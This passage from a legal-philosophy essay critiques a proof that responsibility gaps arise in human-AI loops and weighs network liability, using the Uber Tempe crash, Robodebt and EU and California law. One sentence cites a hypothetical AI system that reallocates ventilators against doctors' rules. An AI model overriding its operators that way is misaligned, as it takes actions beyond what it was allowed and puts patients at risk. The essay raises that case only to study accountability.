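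The proof starts from an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the loop has a share. A lemma (a preliminary result) says that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − x × e, which is 0.44 here. By the foreseeability bound, Maria and the software can therefore each have at most 44% of the responsibility. Their shares add up to at most 88%, but completeness requires 100%, so 12% is left over. In general, the shares add up to at most:

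n × (1 − x × e)

This is less than 1 exactly when x × e is greater than 1 − 1/n.

The last step is simple arithmetic, since two numbers below one half cannot add up to one, and it does not use non-vacuity. The difficult claim is the lemma, which derives from a fact about the software's independence a limit on what everyone in the loop can foresee.

### From information to probability

Tibebu and Shemtaga limit how much information a member has about the outcome, then conclude that the member cannot give the outcome a probability above that limit. But information measures how much a person's knowledge reduces uncertainty, and an outcome can be very likely even if nobody has special knowledge of when it will happen.

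Suppose 90% of the batches of documents that Maria and the software process lead to at least one false accusation. Maria knows this rate, but she cannot tell which batches are affected from anything she sees. In the technical sense, she has no information about the outcome, which satisfies the limit on information. Yet before starting a batch, she can correctly estimate the probability of a false accusation at 90%, more than twice the supposed maximum of 44%. If the same estimate is available to the software, and both affect the rate, each can take half the responsibility. This split satisfies all four axioms as long as the minimum share is no higher than 50%.

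An appendix to the preprint gives a more plausible limit for a simpler case. It adds the overall probability of the outcome, which the lemma leaves out, to a term that depends on information. With no information, this limit would be 90% in the example.

The appendix also offers a more direct argument, which has a similar flaw. It adds the 20% of the software's behaviour that follows the aligned policy to the 24% that others have information about (30% of the remaining 80%), for a total of 44%. But people can sometimes correctly guess an action they have no information about. If the software only decides whether to flag a person, and each answer is equally likely, guesses about the other 56% will be right half the time. Maria would then predict 72% of its decisions correctly. Two members who could each bear up to 72% of the responsibility could together reach 100%.

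The proof therefore fails as it stands. Tibebu and Shemtaga could try to repair the lemma by limiting it to outcomes that are unlikely overall, but such outcomes are hard to foresee anyway, for reasons that may have nothing to do with software.

### Testing the axioms

The foreseeability bound causes a problem for rare harms even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man drives home drunk and kills a pedestrian, and the chance of this on any such trip is 1 in 10,000. If nobody else contributed, completeness assigns him all the responsibility, but the foreseeability bound limits his share to 0.01%. Under these axioms, nobody can be fully responsible for a death that almost everyone would blame on the driver.

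Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that groups below the threshold always have a legitimate way of sharing responsibility. To show this, they assume that the probabilities with which the members could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1. That assumption fails for the drunk driver, and it would fail for most people who cause accidents.

The axiom could be revised to depend on whether the driver could foresee the danger, which he plainly could, rather than on how probable the death was. But an editor who knows that software sometimes confuses people with the same name can also foresee a danger, so the revised axiom would no longer limit the editor's share to 44%.

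The law often does not rely on this axiom. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay without being at fault, and under vicarious liability, a careful employer is liable for an employee's wrong that it could not have foreseen. Courts also do not always divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any of several wrongdoers, who then divide it among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness because it leaves no part of the harm unassigned, but it does so by making each defendant liable for the whole loss.

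Tibebu and Shemtaga might answer that these rules decide who pays, while their theorem concerns who is responsible in a deeper sense. But dividing responsibility into shares is no more natural in that sense. If two people push a stranger off a bridge together, each can deserve full blame for the murder, even though the other helped.

The proof's central outcome is also unusual, because nobody outside the loop can affect it. According to the appendix, every mixed loop has such an outcome, since an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members respond to one another. But an outsider can change what the rules are applied to. If the editor stops sending Maria leaked documents, she and the software will accuse nobody, even though each would still respond to the other in the same way. The proof therefore excludes the editor, the supplier and the publisher without showing that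 they had no effect.

Adding a person to the loop can also raise the threshold, with a strange result. Suppose the software's flags go to Maria, her reviews go to Tom, and only Tom's corrections go back to the software. The smallest loop now has three members, and the threshold rises to about 0.67. Compound autonomy of 0.56 is below that, so adding Tom makes full responsibility possible again, whether or not he understands the software. Most writers on the problem of many hands worry about the reverse, that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people take part.

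Tibebu and Shemtaga say that no amount of transparency can remove the impossibility if autonomy stays the same. But by their definition, transparency can lower epistemic autonomy. If a display of the software's reasons reduced e from 0.7 to 0.6, compound autonomy would fall to 0.48, below the threshold for two members, even though the software could still act without approval as often as before.

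Their hospital example does not show a gap either. They introduce the problem with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' rules, and say that existing frameworks cannot satisfactorily identify who is accountable when a patient dies. In their worked version, three AI systems assist five doctors. The relevant compound autonomy is 0.175, below the threshold of 0.667, so by their theory the hospital can assign responsibility in full.

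### What the simulations can confirm

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial groups, with random levels of autonomy and random connections among five people and five AI systems. They report that some responsibility was left over in every group above the threshold and in none below it.

For each group, they calculated the amount left over with the formula from the proof:

1 − n × (1 − x × e)

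This is positive exactly when x × e exceeds 1 − 1/n, so the result follows from algebra whatever numbers the computer draws. The simulations could reveal a programming error but not a mistake in the lemma, because they assumed the lemma's limit.

A more demanding simulation would have artificial members act in a loop many times and record how often each outcome occurred. Researchers could then calculate the probability that each member could have assigned to each outcome beforehand. The simulation could refute the lemma by producing one group in which a member exceeded the limit, but it could not prove the lemma, even if thousands of groups stayed within the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent, and that testing whether it describes real systems would require measuring autonomy in those systems.

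They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members, and note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. Beckers and Teubner might welcome this, but attributing the harm to the group is then one of several ways to relax the axioms, and the drunk driver example gives a better reason to relax the foreseeability bound instead.

### The test-car death in Tempe

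Investigations of actual harm can show whether a serious search finds responsible individuals. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The trade publication Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards where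 she had put her phone.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

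Some of the causes were specific management decisions. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. It changed the software afterwards and told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB also made recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which replied in a letter about safety self-assessments by companies that test such cars (NHTSA, 2020).

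Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on the nearest human in this way. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the company behind it. *Liable, but Not in Control* describes a related arrangement called quasi-automation, in which people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Self-driving cars are one of the paper's three cases.

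Elish's idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez could have braked, and watching the road was her job, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking away. The criminal case reflected her part in the crash much better than Uber's.

Tempe therefore shows a different problem from the one in premise 6. There were people to blame, but blame was unevenly distributed. Investigators could say what the software did, what Vasquez did and what Uber had failed to do. Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have saved Herzberg, so their effects were not additive, but people could still find fault with both.

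Beckers and Teubner could reply that the car was a digital assistant and not part of an association, since Vasquez and the software hardly adjusted to each other. They could also point out that the NTSB blamed Uber's safety culture without naming managers. A safety culture belongs to an organisation, and Pettit would say that the organisation can be at fault. But that organisation was Uber, an existing company, and treating Vasquez and the software as one actor would have drawn attention away from Uber.

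### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. A program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden income while unemployed, and would have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

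The law did not allow the government to establish debts this way. The government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes traced the scheme to decisions by named people. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would require new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year stated that none was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew that the proposal was misleading and kept silent.

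Other decisions kept the scheme going. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the rulings were not published, the scheme continued. When the press criticised it in 2017, the minister Alan Tudge had his office release information about people who had complained, which Holmes called an abuse of power.

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

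Robodebt applied a fixed rule, so it does not test Matthias's claim about learning machines. It is a case of many hands, with lawyers, officials and ministers each controlling part of the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such bureaucracies can create gaps in culpability even without a learning system, and in 2021 Robodebt might have looked like such a gap. The judge who approved the settlement that year thought the evidence pointed to a massive blunder, not to officials who knew the scheme was unlawful. Two years later, with more documents and testimony, Holmes found that some officials had known enough to stop the scheme. The victims' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

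In both cases, then, nobody seemed to be at fault because evidence was lacking, and an inquiry supplied much of it. Two prominent cases cannot show that this always happens. Governments tend to hold inquiries when they suspect serious misconduct, so they are less likely to investigate a harm that occurred even though everyone took care. Investigators who know the outcome may also judge earlier decisions too harshly.

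Holmes could also compel ministers and officials to testify and produce documents. Someone disputing a debt of a few thousand dollars could not, and so had no practical way to hold the responsible officials to account. A court could help by requiring the government to prove each debt, or by making it pay without proof of who was at fault. Neither remedy would require the court to find that no individual was responsible.

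## Who should pay: the association, the firm or the individual

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without finding that they did anything wrong. A careful employer, for example, may have to pay for harm caused by a careless driver, but only if the driver made a mistake. Network liability, which Beckers and Teubner propose for human-algorithm associations, treats the association as the wrongdoer even if no individual made a mistake, although the association has no legal existence and no money.

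### From the association to its members

Network liability applies only where principal-agent liability fails. X's lawyers would first ask whether the newspaper or a reporter breached a duty, and then whether the software made a wrongful decision for which the newspaper is liable as its user. If both claims failed, they would bring a claim against the association and have to show that people and software together reached an unlawful decision that harmed X, and that nobody can trace the decision or the harm to any one of them.

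The court would first attribute the wrongful act to the association, without working out what each person and program contributed. It would then make the members pay, including the software's producer, programmers and traders as well as the people who work with it. Beckers and Teubner argue that the members should pay because they built the network, control it at least indirectly and profit from it. Each member's final share depends on its economic benefit and its control.

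They are less clear about whom X should sue. In one passage of their article, each member is liable for its own share unless a single company coordinates the network by contract. Under the rules later in the article, the producer is the main target in every case. When they return to the newsroom, X can sue the news organisation or the producer, whichever is the "central node". According to Ochs, the German edition of their book goes further and lets the victim claim the full amount from any member as a "one stop shop". The member who pays then recovers the others' shares from them.

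### A judgment for one million euros

Suppose a court awards X damages of 1,000,000 euros and sets the shares at 50% for the software's producer, 35% for the news organisation and 15% for a freelance programmer who adapted the software. The producer pays X the whole sum, then recovers 350,000 euros from the news organisation and 150,000 euros from the programmer. X has to sue only one defendant, and the three members can argue about their shares after he is paid.

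Now suppose the news organisation is insolvent and pays nothing. The rules in Beckers and Teubner's article do not say who bears its share. There are at least three possibilities:

| Who bears the missing 350,000 euros | X receives | Producer pays | Programmer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, because each member owes only its own share | €650,000 | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| The producer, because it paid first | €1,000,000 | €850,000 | €150,000 |
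| The producer and the programmer, in the ratio 50 to 15 | €1,000,000 | €769,231 | €230,769 |

The last row follows the German Civil Code's default rule for joint debtors, which divides a missing contribution among the remaining debtors. It treats the producer more fairly than the second row does, but it makes a freelancer pay part of a bankrupt newspaper's share.

The choice of defendant matters if the producer is the insolvent member. X will receive little or nothing if he may sue only the producer, even if the news organisation is rich. If he may sue any member, he can recover 1,000,000 euros from the news organisation. Under the German rule, the news organisation would bear 700,000 euros of this and the programmer 300,000, twice the programmer's original share. The "one stop shop" therefore protects X best, but it exposes every member to the risk that the others cannot pay, so small suppliers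 would have to insure against the insolvency of companies they may never have dealt with.

### The models for network liability

García-Micó, who reviewed the English edition of the book for the *European Review of Private Law*, places network liability between market-share liability and the liability of organisations. US courts developed market-share liability for the victims of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug prescribed to pregnant women, which caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the daughters could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

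In the DES cases, a company that sold 20% of the pills probably caused about 20% of the injuries. If it pays 20% of the damages in every case, it pays about as much overall as it would if every victim could identify the right manufacturer. The producer's 50% network share doesn't estimate the probability that the producer harmed X, because the theory assumes that all the members harmed him together. The DES manufacturers had also all sold the harmful product, whereas the members of an association may all have behaved properly. The analogy therefore supports dividing a payment when proof is missing, but not charging people who did nothing wrong.

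The other model is the German *Gesamthand* ("joint hand"), in which partners own assets together and no partner can sell a share in a particular asset. Creditors of a civil-law partnership can demand the full debt from any partner, who then settles with the others. This is close to the "one stop shop". The *Gesamthand* is also a precedent for recognising a group without legislation. *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (Gruber, 2014) describes how civil-law partnerships had long dealt with outsiders under their own identity before Germany's Federal Court of Justice granted them limited legal subjectivity.

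Partners, however, agree to pursue a common purpose, and each can usually find out who the others are and how reliable they seem. A company that sells name-matching software to hundreds of customers has not agreed to publish accusations with any of them. German partnership law also changed in January 2024. The partnership itself now owns its assets, so the *Gesamthand* no longer applies to partnerships, although partners remain personally liable for the debts. The reform wrote into statute the legal capacity that the courts had recognised in 2001. German law still does not class such a partnership as a legal person, but the partnership can hold rights and debts in its own name, which is more than Beckers and Teubner currently seek for associations.

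### The algorithm's legal status

They consider three ways for the law to classify an association and the algorithm in it:

- The association becomes a legal person, with rights, duties and liabilities of its own.
- The algorithm has no status. Courts use the purpose of the participants' contract to interpret what the software declares and to work out each participant's rights and obligations.
- The algorithm becomes a "network node", which takes part in the association but is not a legal person.

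Beckers and Teubner prefer the network node as a compromise between the other two. Making the association a legal person would, in their words, "break completely new ground". The table of contents of *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* presents legal personhood as a proposal for future law and network liability as a solution under existing law. Yet the later article states that current law provides no liability for a human-machine association. Both can be true only if courts can develop network liability from existing principles without new legislation, much as they once did for partnerships.

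The algorithm's legal status doesn't affect the judgment for X. The algorithm owns and earns nothing, so its share is zero, and the other three members pay 50%, 35% and 15% whether the law calls it a node, a tool or neither. Its status could matter in a different dispute, for instance if the members disagreed about whether they had to pay a seller for documents the software had ordered. García-Micó reads the book as giving limited legal capacity to the network instead of the algorithm, which would at least give the court something to attribute the wrong to.

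Marietta Auer, a German private law scholar, thinks that collective responsibility requires no new status. Her *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019) responds to the article in which Teubner first distinguished the three risks. She points out that a manufacturer is liable for its products whatever its legal form, and does not acquire legal capacity by being liable. When a car injures someone, the law makes the manufacturer compensate them, without turning the many people who contributed to the car into a collective person.

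Beckers and Teubner can reply that network liability also collects money only from existing people and companies, but then their collective actor neither pays nor appears in court. The sociologist Alfons Bora suggests what purpose it might serve. Bora, who is more sympathetic to Teubner than Auer is, would grant algorithms legal subjectivity as addresses to which people attribute communication. In computer networks, however, Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, thinks the law only constructs a "vanishing point". This construction stops an endless search along chains of causes, but does not turn the flow of communication into a collective actor. If the same is true of associations, a judge could end the search for a culprit and divide the damages without accepting premise 4.

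### Proving that nobody was responsible

X would have to show that nobody can attribute the decision to a person or program, but he has never seen the newsroom, and the newspaper and its supplier hold the logs. Either company could defeat his claim by producing evidence that a reporter had been careless. X could then sue the newspaper for the reporter's carelessness, but he would have to make a new argument and perhaps bring a new case.

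X could also lose both claims. Suppose a court accepts a fact only if it is at least 90% certain, and the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a reporter was careless. X can then prove neither that the reporter was careless nor that everyone was careful. He would get no compensation at any probability between 10% and 90%, although one of the two claims must be valid.

Courts could close this gap simply by applying network liability whenever X fails to prove an individual fault, without requiring him to prove that none exists. Beckers and Teubner's wording allows this reading, since their test is whether causal links "cannot be established". But the rule would then cover many cases in which somebody was at fault and the evidence is merely missing. In those cases, it would be simpler to make the newspaper prove that it and its staff took care. Auer expects the law to move in this direction, towards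 stricter standards of care and rules of evidence that depend on whose sphere the harm came from.

X must also show that the joint decision was unlawful. This condition distinguishes network liability from strict liability, under which any harm would be enough. A false accusation is easy to call unlawful, but it is harder to say what makes a joint decision negligent when every member was careful. If the answer is that a careful association would have tested the reporters and the software together, a court may be able to hold the publisher or the supplier directly liable, whichever could have arranged the test.

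### Measuring benefit and control

Beckers and Teubner attribute the act to the association so that nobody has to divide it among the members, but the court still has to divide the damages when it sets their shares. Suppose an accountant finds that 20% of the economic benefit goes to the producer, 60% to the news organisation and 20% to the programmer, while an engineer estimates their control at 80%, 10% and 10%. If the court weights benefit and control equally, the shares are the 50%, 35% and 15% of the example. The producer's share falls to 35% if benefit gets three times the weight of control, and rises to 65% if control gets three times the weight of benefit. Under these weightings, the producer owes between 350,000 and 650,000 euros, and the rules do not specify which weighting to use.

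The engineer's figures are also open to dispute. The producer can change how the software treats every name in the archive, while the editor can stop any accusation before it appears, and no common unit measures both powers. A profitable newspaper might also publish the investigation at a loss for its reputation, which would make it unclear whether the newspaper benefited from the work.

These difficulties are real, but courts can manage them, since they already divide losses between careless drivers by rough judgment. The members can also agree on their shares when they sign the software licence. That agreement would cover every later story, and setting the shares once is easier than working them out for each decision. If one member pays X first, a long dispute about the shares harms only the members.

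### Members who took care

The rules make "the human members within the hybrid" liable, which, read literally, includes reporters. If the court gave Maria a 2% share, she would owe 20,000 euros even though she did her work carefully. Beckers and Teubner could avoid this result by making employers liable in place of their staff, as they usually are when the employees were not at fault, but this would not protect the freelance programmer.

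The larger objection is that even the companies have done nothing wrong. Auer argues that compensation is the exception in private law. Most harm is accidental in the legal sense, and the victim bears the loss without anyone considering this a scandal. The law does not have a gap just because software contributed to a loss. On this view, Beckers and Teubner have to explain why X should be compensated when most accident victims are not.

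Ochs reports one of their answers, an economic argument that people who are immune from liability for the harm they cause will engage in too much of the harmful activity. A newspaper that never pays for blameless errors may run many automated investigations, because the people it falsely accuses bear part of the cost. The argument is sound, but it supports strict liability just as well and does not depend on an association.

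Teubner has also argued that the law should treat human and non-human assistants equally. If a newspaper replaces a researcher with a program, the people it writes about should not lose a claim they would otherwise have had. The argument is persuasive for digital assistance, but it counts against network liability in the newsroom. If three careful journalists working without software combined their findings into a false accusation, a negligence claim against them would fail. Giving X a claim because one of the three was a program would treat him better than the victim of an all-human newsroom. To be consistent, Beckers and Teubner would have to extend network liability to careful groups of people, a much larger change to the law than their title suggests.

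### What the shares do to incentives

Fixed shares can also discourage precautions, which is Holmström's problem again. Suppose the news organisation could have prevented the accusation against X by spending 400,000 euros on extra checks. The checks would have been worthwhile, since they would have prevented 1,000,000 euros of harm. But the organisation would pay only 350,000 euros for that harm under network liability, so it would lose money by making the checks.

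Ordinary liability and bargaining both reduce this problem. If a court would consider the newspaper careless for skipping the checks, the newspaper would have to pay all the damages. Its incentive is therefore weak only for precautions that the law does not require or that a court cannot verify. The producer, which stands to lose 500,000 euros, could also offer to pay 100,000 euros towards the checks, leaving both companies better off. Such bargains are realistic between a newspaper and its main supplier, but less so when a dozen companies contribute to one system.

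Auer doubts that liability can influence software at all, because threatening a program with damages makes no sense when its makers could program it not to cause the harm. This is a strong objection to giving software its own assets and debts, the outcome Teubner's critics feared, but a weak one to network liability, which puts pressure on producers and publishers.

García-Micó's review is much more favourable. He concludes that the book's rules balance compensation, innovation and prevention well, and he approves of their reliance on existing legal institutions. His only reservation is about the book's remaining proposal, a worldwide compensation fund.

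### A fund for interconnected algorithms

Beckers and Teubner would put a regulator in charge of the fund for interconnected algorithms and make the companies in the industry contribute according to their market share. After a disaster, the regulator could also demand money or repairs from the companies best able to solve the problem. Their model is the US Superfund, which pays for cleaning up polluted land. The regulator could order companies to build firewalls, slow their systems down or, as a last resort, shut them off.

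After a flash crash, investors could claim from the fund only if the trading algorithms had broken a legal rule, so that it would not insure them against ordinary market losses. This condition is hard to reconcile with Beckers and Teubner's description of such crashes as harm from algorithms that each act correctly. García-Micó expects countries to struggle to agree on a worldwide fund, and considers the book's alternative of a European fund, whose rules might spread to other countries, more realistic.

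X could not fall back on the fund if his claim against the association failed, because reporters took part in the decision against him.

### X against the newspaper

In practice, X would probably sue the newspaper for defamation. He would not need to show who made the mistake, because a newspaper is liable for what it publishes, whether the error came from a reporter, a source or a program. At common law, the publisher's care was no excuse either. In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), the newspaper had correctly reported that a Harold Newstead had gone to prison for bigamy. Another Harold Newstead, who lived in the same part of London, sued. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to him even though it had meant somebody else. X has much the same complaint, because the newsroom confused him with his namesake.

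Under this rule, the news organisation can be liable without any finding against a journalist or the software, and it usually has more money than a journalist. Beckers and Teubner are therefore wrong to say without qualification that nobody is liable if the software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its output.

Modern law gives careful publishers more protection. England's Defamation Act 2013 gives a newspaper a defence if the story concerned a matter of public interest and the newspaper reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A newspaper that checked its findings thoroughly may well succeed in this defence. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault on a publisher that defames a private person. Public officials and public figures must prove that the publisher knew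 the story was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

American courts have also considered whether an organisation knows what its members know separately. In *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had published an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have revealed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove that the newspaper knew of the errors, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. A court that followed this approach would not combine Tom's doubts about the payment with the classifier's data about the account into one guilty mind.

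X may therefore receive nothing when everyone took care, as Beckers and Teubner say. But legislators and judges deliberately left that loss with him to protect reporting on matters of public interest, not because they lacked the concept of a collective wrongdoer. Under network liability, they would have to decide whether the association can rely on the same defence. Allowing it would again leave X with nothing, while refusing it would make the newspaper pay for a story that the defence exists to protect.

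X may care more about removing the accusation than about money, and some remedies of this kind do not depend on fault. Gruber explains that in intellectual property disputes, German courts order website operators to stop or remove an infringement they caused through no fault of their own, if they breached a duty to examine what others posted. Courts can also order a German newspaper to stop repeating a false allegation even if its reporters were careful.

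### Corporate, joint and strict liability

A company can be liable for its own poor organisation as well as for its employees' mistakes. If the newspaper's editors never tested how reporters responded to the software's flags, X can argue that the company failed to organise its work properly, without identifying which editor should have thought of it. This liability covers the newsroom whose reporters approved 80% of wrong flags, but not one that tested how reporters and software worked together and still made a mistake.

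Under joint liability, X would not have to show how much of the harm the newspaper and the supplier each caused, but he would first have to show that both did wrong. Srinivasan suggests that where agents from several companies interact, legislators could go further by making the companies jointly liable, dividing the loss by fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This presumption would work much like network liability in which the producer pays first, but it does not require a collective actor.

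A German decision about an eBay account suggests how courts might deal with missing records. A man kept his login details in a desk that his wife could open, and she used his account to offer a necklace in a listing that used the Cartier name. As Gruber recounts, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2009 that the husband must be treated as if he had acted himself, because his carelessness had created the danger that others could not tell who was trading under the account. A newspaper that keeps no record of what its software flagged creates a similar uncertainty, so a court could hold it responsible for the resulting decision.

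Gruber's *Vermittler, Störer, Rechtsverletzer* (2014) interprets such cases as a new "hybrid liability", in which courts partly replace individual responsibility with the responsibility of associations of humans and things. Beckers and Teubner want to continue this trend. But in the eBay case the court named one person and one failure, so the case also fits the view that individual responsibility can expand to deal with new technology.

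Strict liability is the simplest alternative. A legislature could make the newspaper pay whenever its automated investigations harm an innocent person, and X would not have to prove fault or dense interaction. Beckers and Teubner object that the operator would pay for risks that the producer or programmer created. They also warn that legislators tend to adopt such rules for technologies in the news, so that car makers face strict liability while patients harmed by software in hospital go unprotected. The newspaper could address the first problem by negotiating a right to recover part of its losses from the supplier. For journalism, the harm to free expression is a stronger objection than either.

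### EU and California law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but courts can presume the last two in some cases unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A court presumes a defect, for example, if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

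The directive handles some joint harms well. If defective diagnostic software and a doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation even though the doctor contributed, so the patient does not have to prove how much of the injury each caused. In judging whether the software is defective, a court also considers how people will foreseeably use it, which could include trusting its flags too much.

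The directive does little for X. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so X has a claim only if the accusation makes him ill, for instance with diagnosed depression. If the newsroom accuses a company, the company has no claim, because the directive protects only natural persons. The presumptions can fill gaps in the evidence of a defect, but they do not help when the software had no defect.

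In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Mozilla (2025) warned that businesses and consumers would face fragmented rules across 27 member states. The withdrawal makes it harder to prove claims for financial loss and other harms outside the product directive, but the proposal would not have helped X against a group in which nobody was at fault.

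EU legislators have also preferred individual liability in other areas. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive made large companies responsible for some abuses by their suppliers. According to *Beyond the individual company*, legislators still relied on the liability of individual companies because they lacked a clear justification for anything wider. The article argues for network liability in such supply chains.

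Under California's AB 316, which Srinivasan discusses, the newspaper and its supplier could not argue in their defence that the software acted autonomously, because both had "developed, modified, or used" it. The law removes only that defence and creates no new claim, so X must still prove everything that defamation or negligence law requires. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

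| Law | What it offers X | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A claim against the software's manufacturer if a defect damages his health, with easier proof | Reputation, purely financial loss, companies' losses, and harm from software without a defect |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Nothing, although it would have made a defendant's fault easier to link to the harm | Harm without anyone's fault, even if the proposal had become law |
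| California's AB 316 | Protection from the argument that the AI acted by itself | Any harm for which he cannot prove the elements of an existing claim |

The clearest remaining gap is financial loss that several careful companies cause together without publishing anything. Suppose three banks share software that learns from their loan officers' decisions, and all three wrongly refuse credit to a small company, which then fails. The company cannot sue for defamation if nobody told an outsider anything false about it, and the product directive does not protect companies. Network liability could make the banks and the software's producer pay, but only if a court could identify a legal duty they had breached together, and banks generally have no duty to lend.
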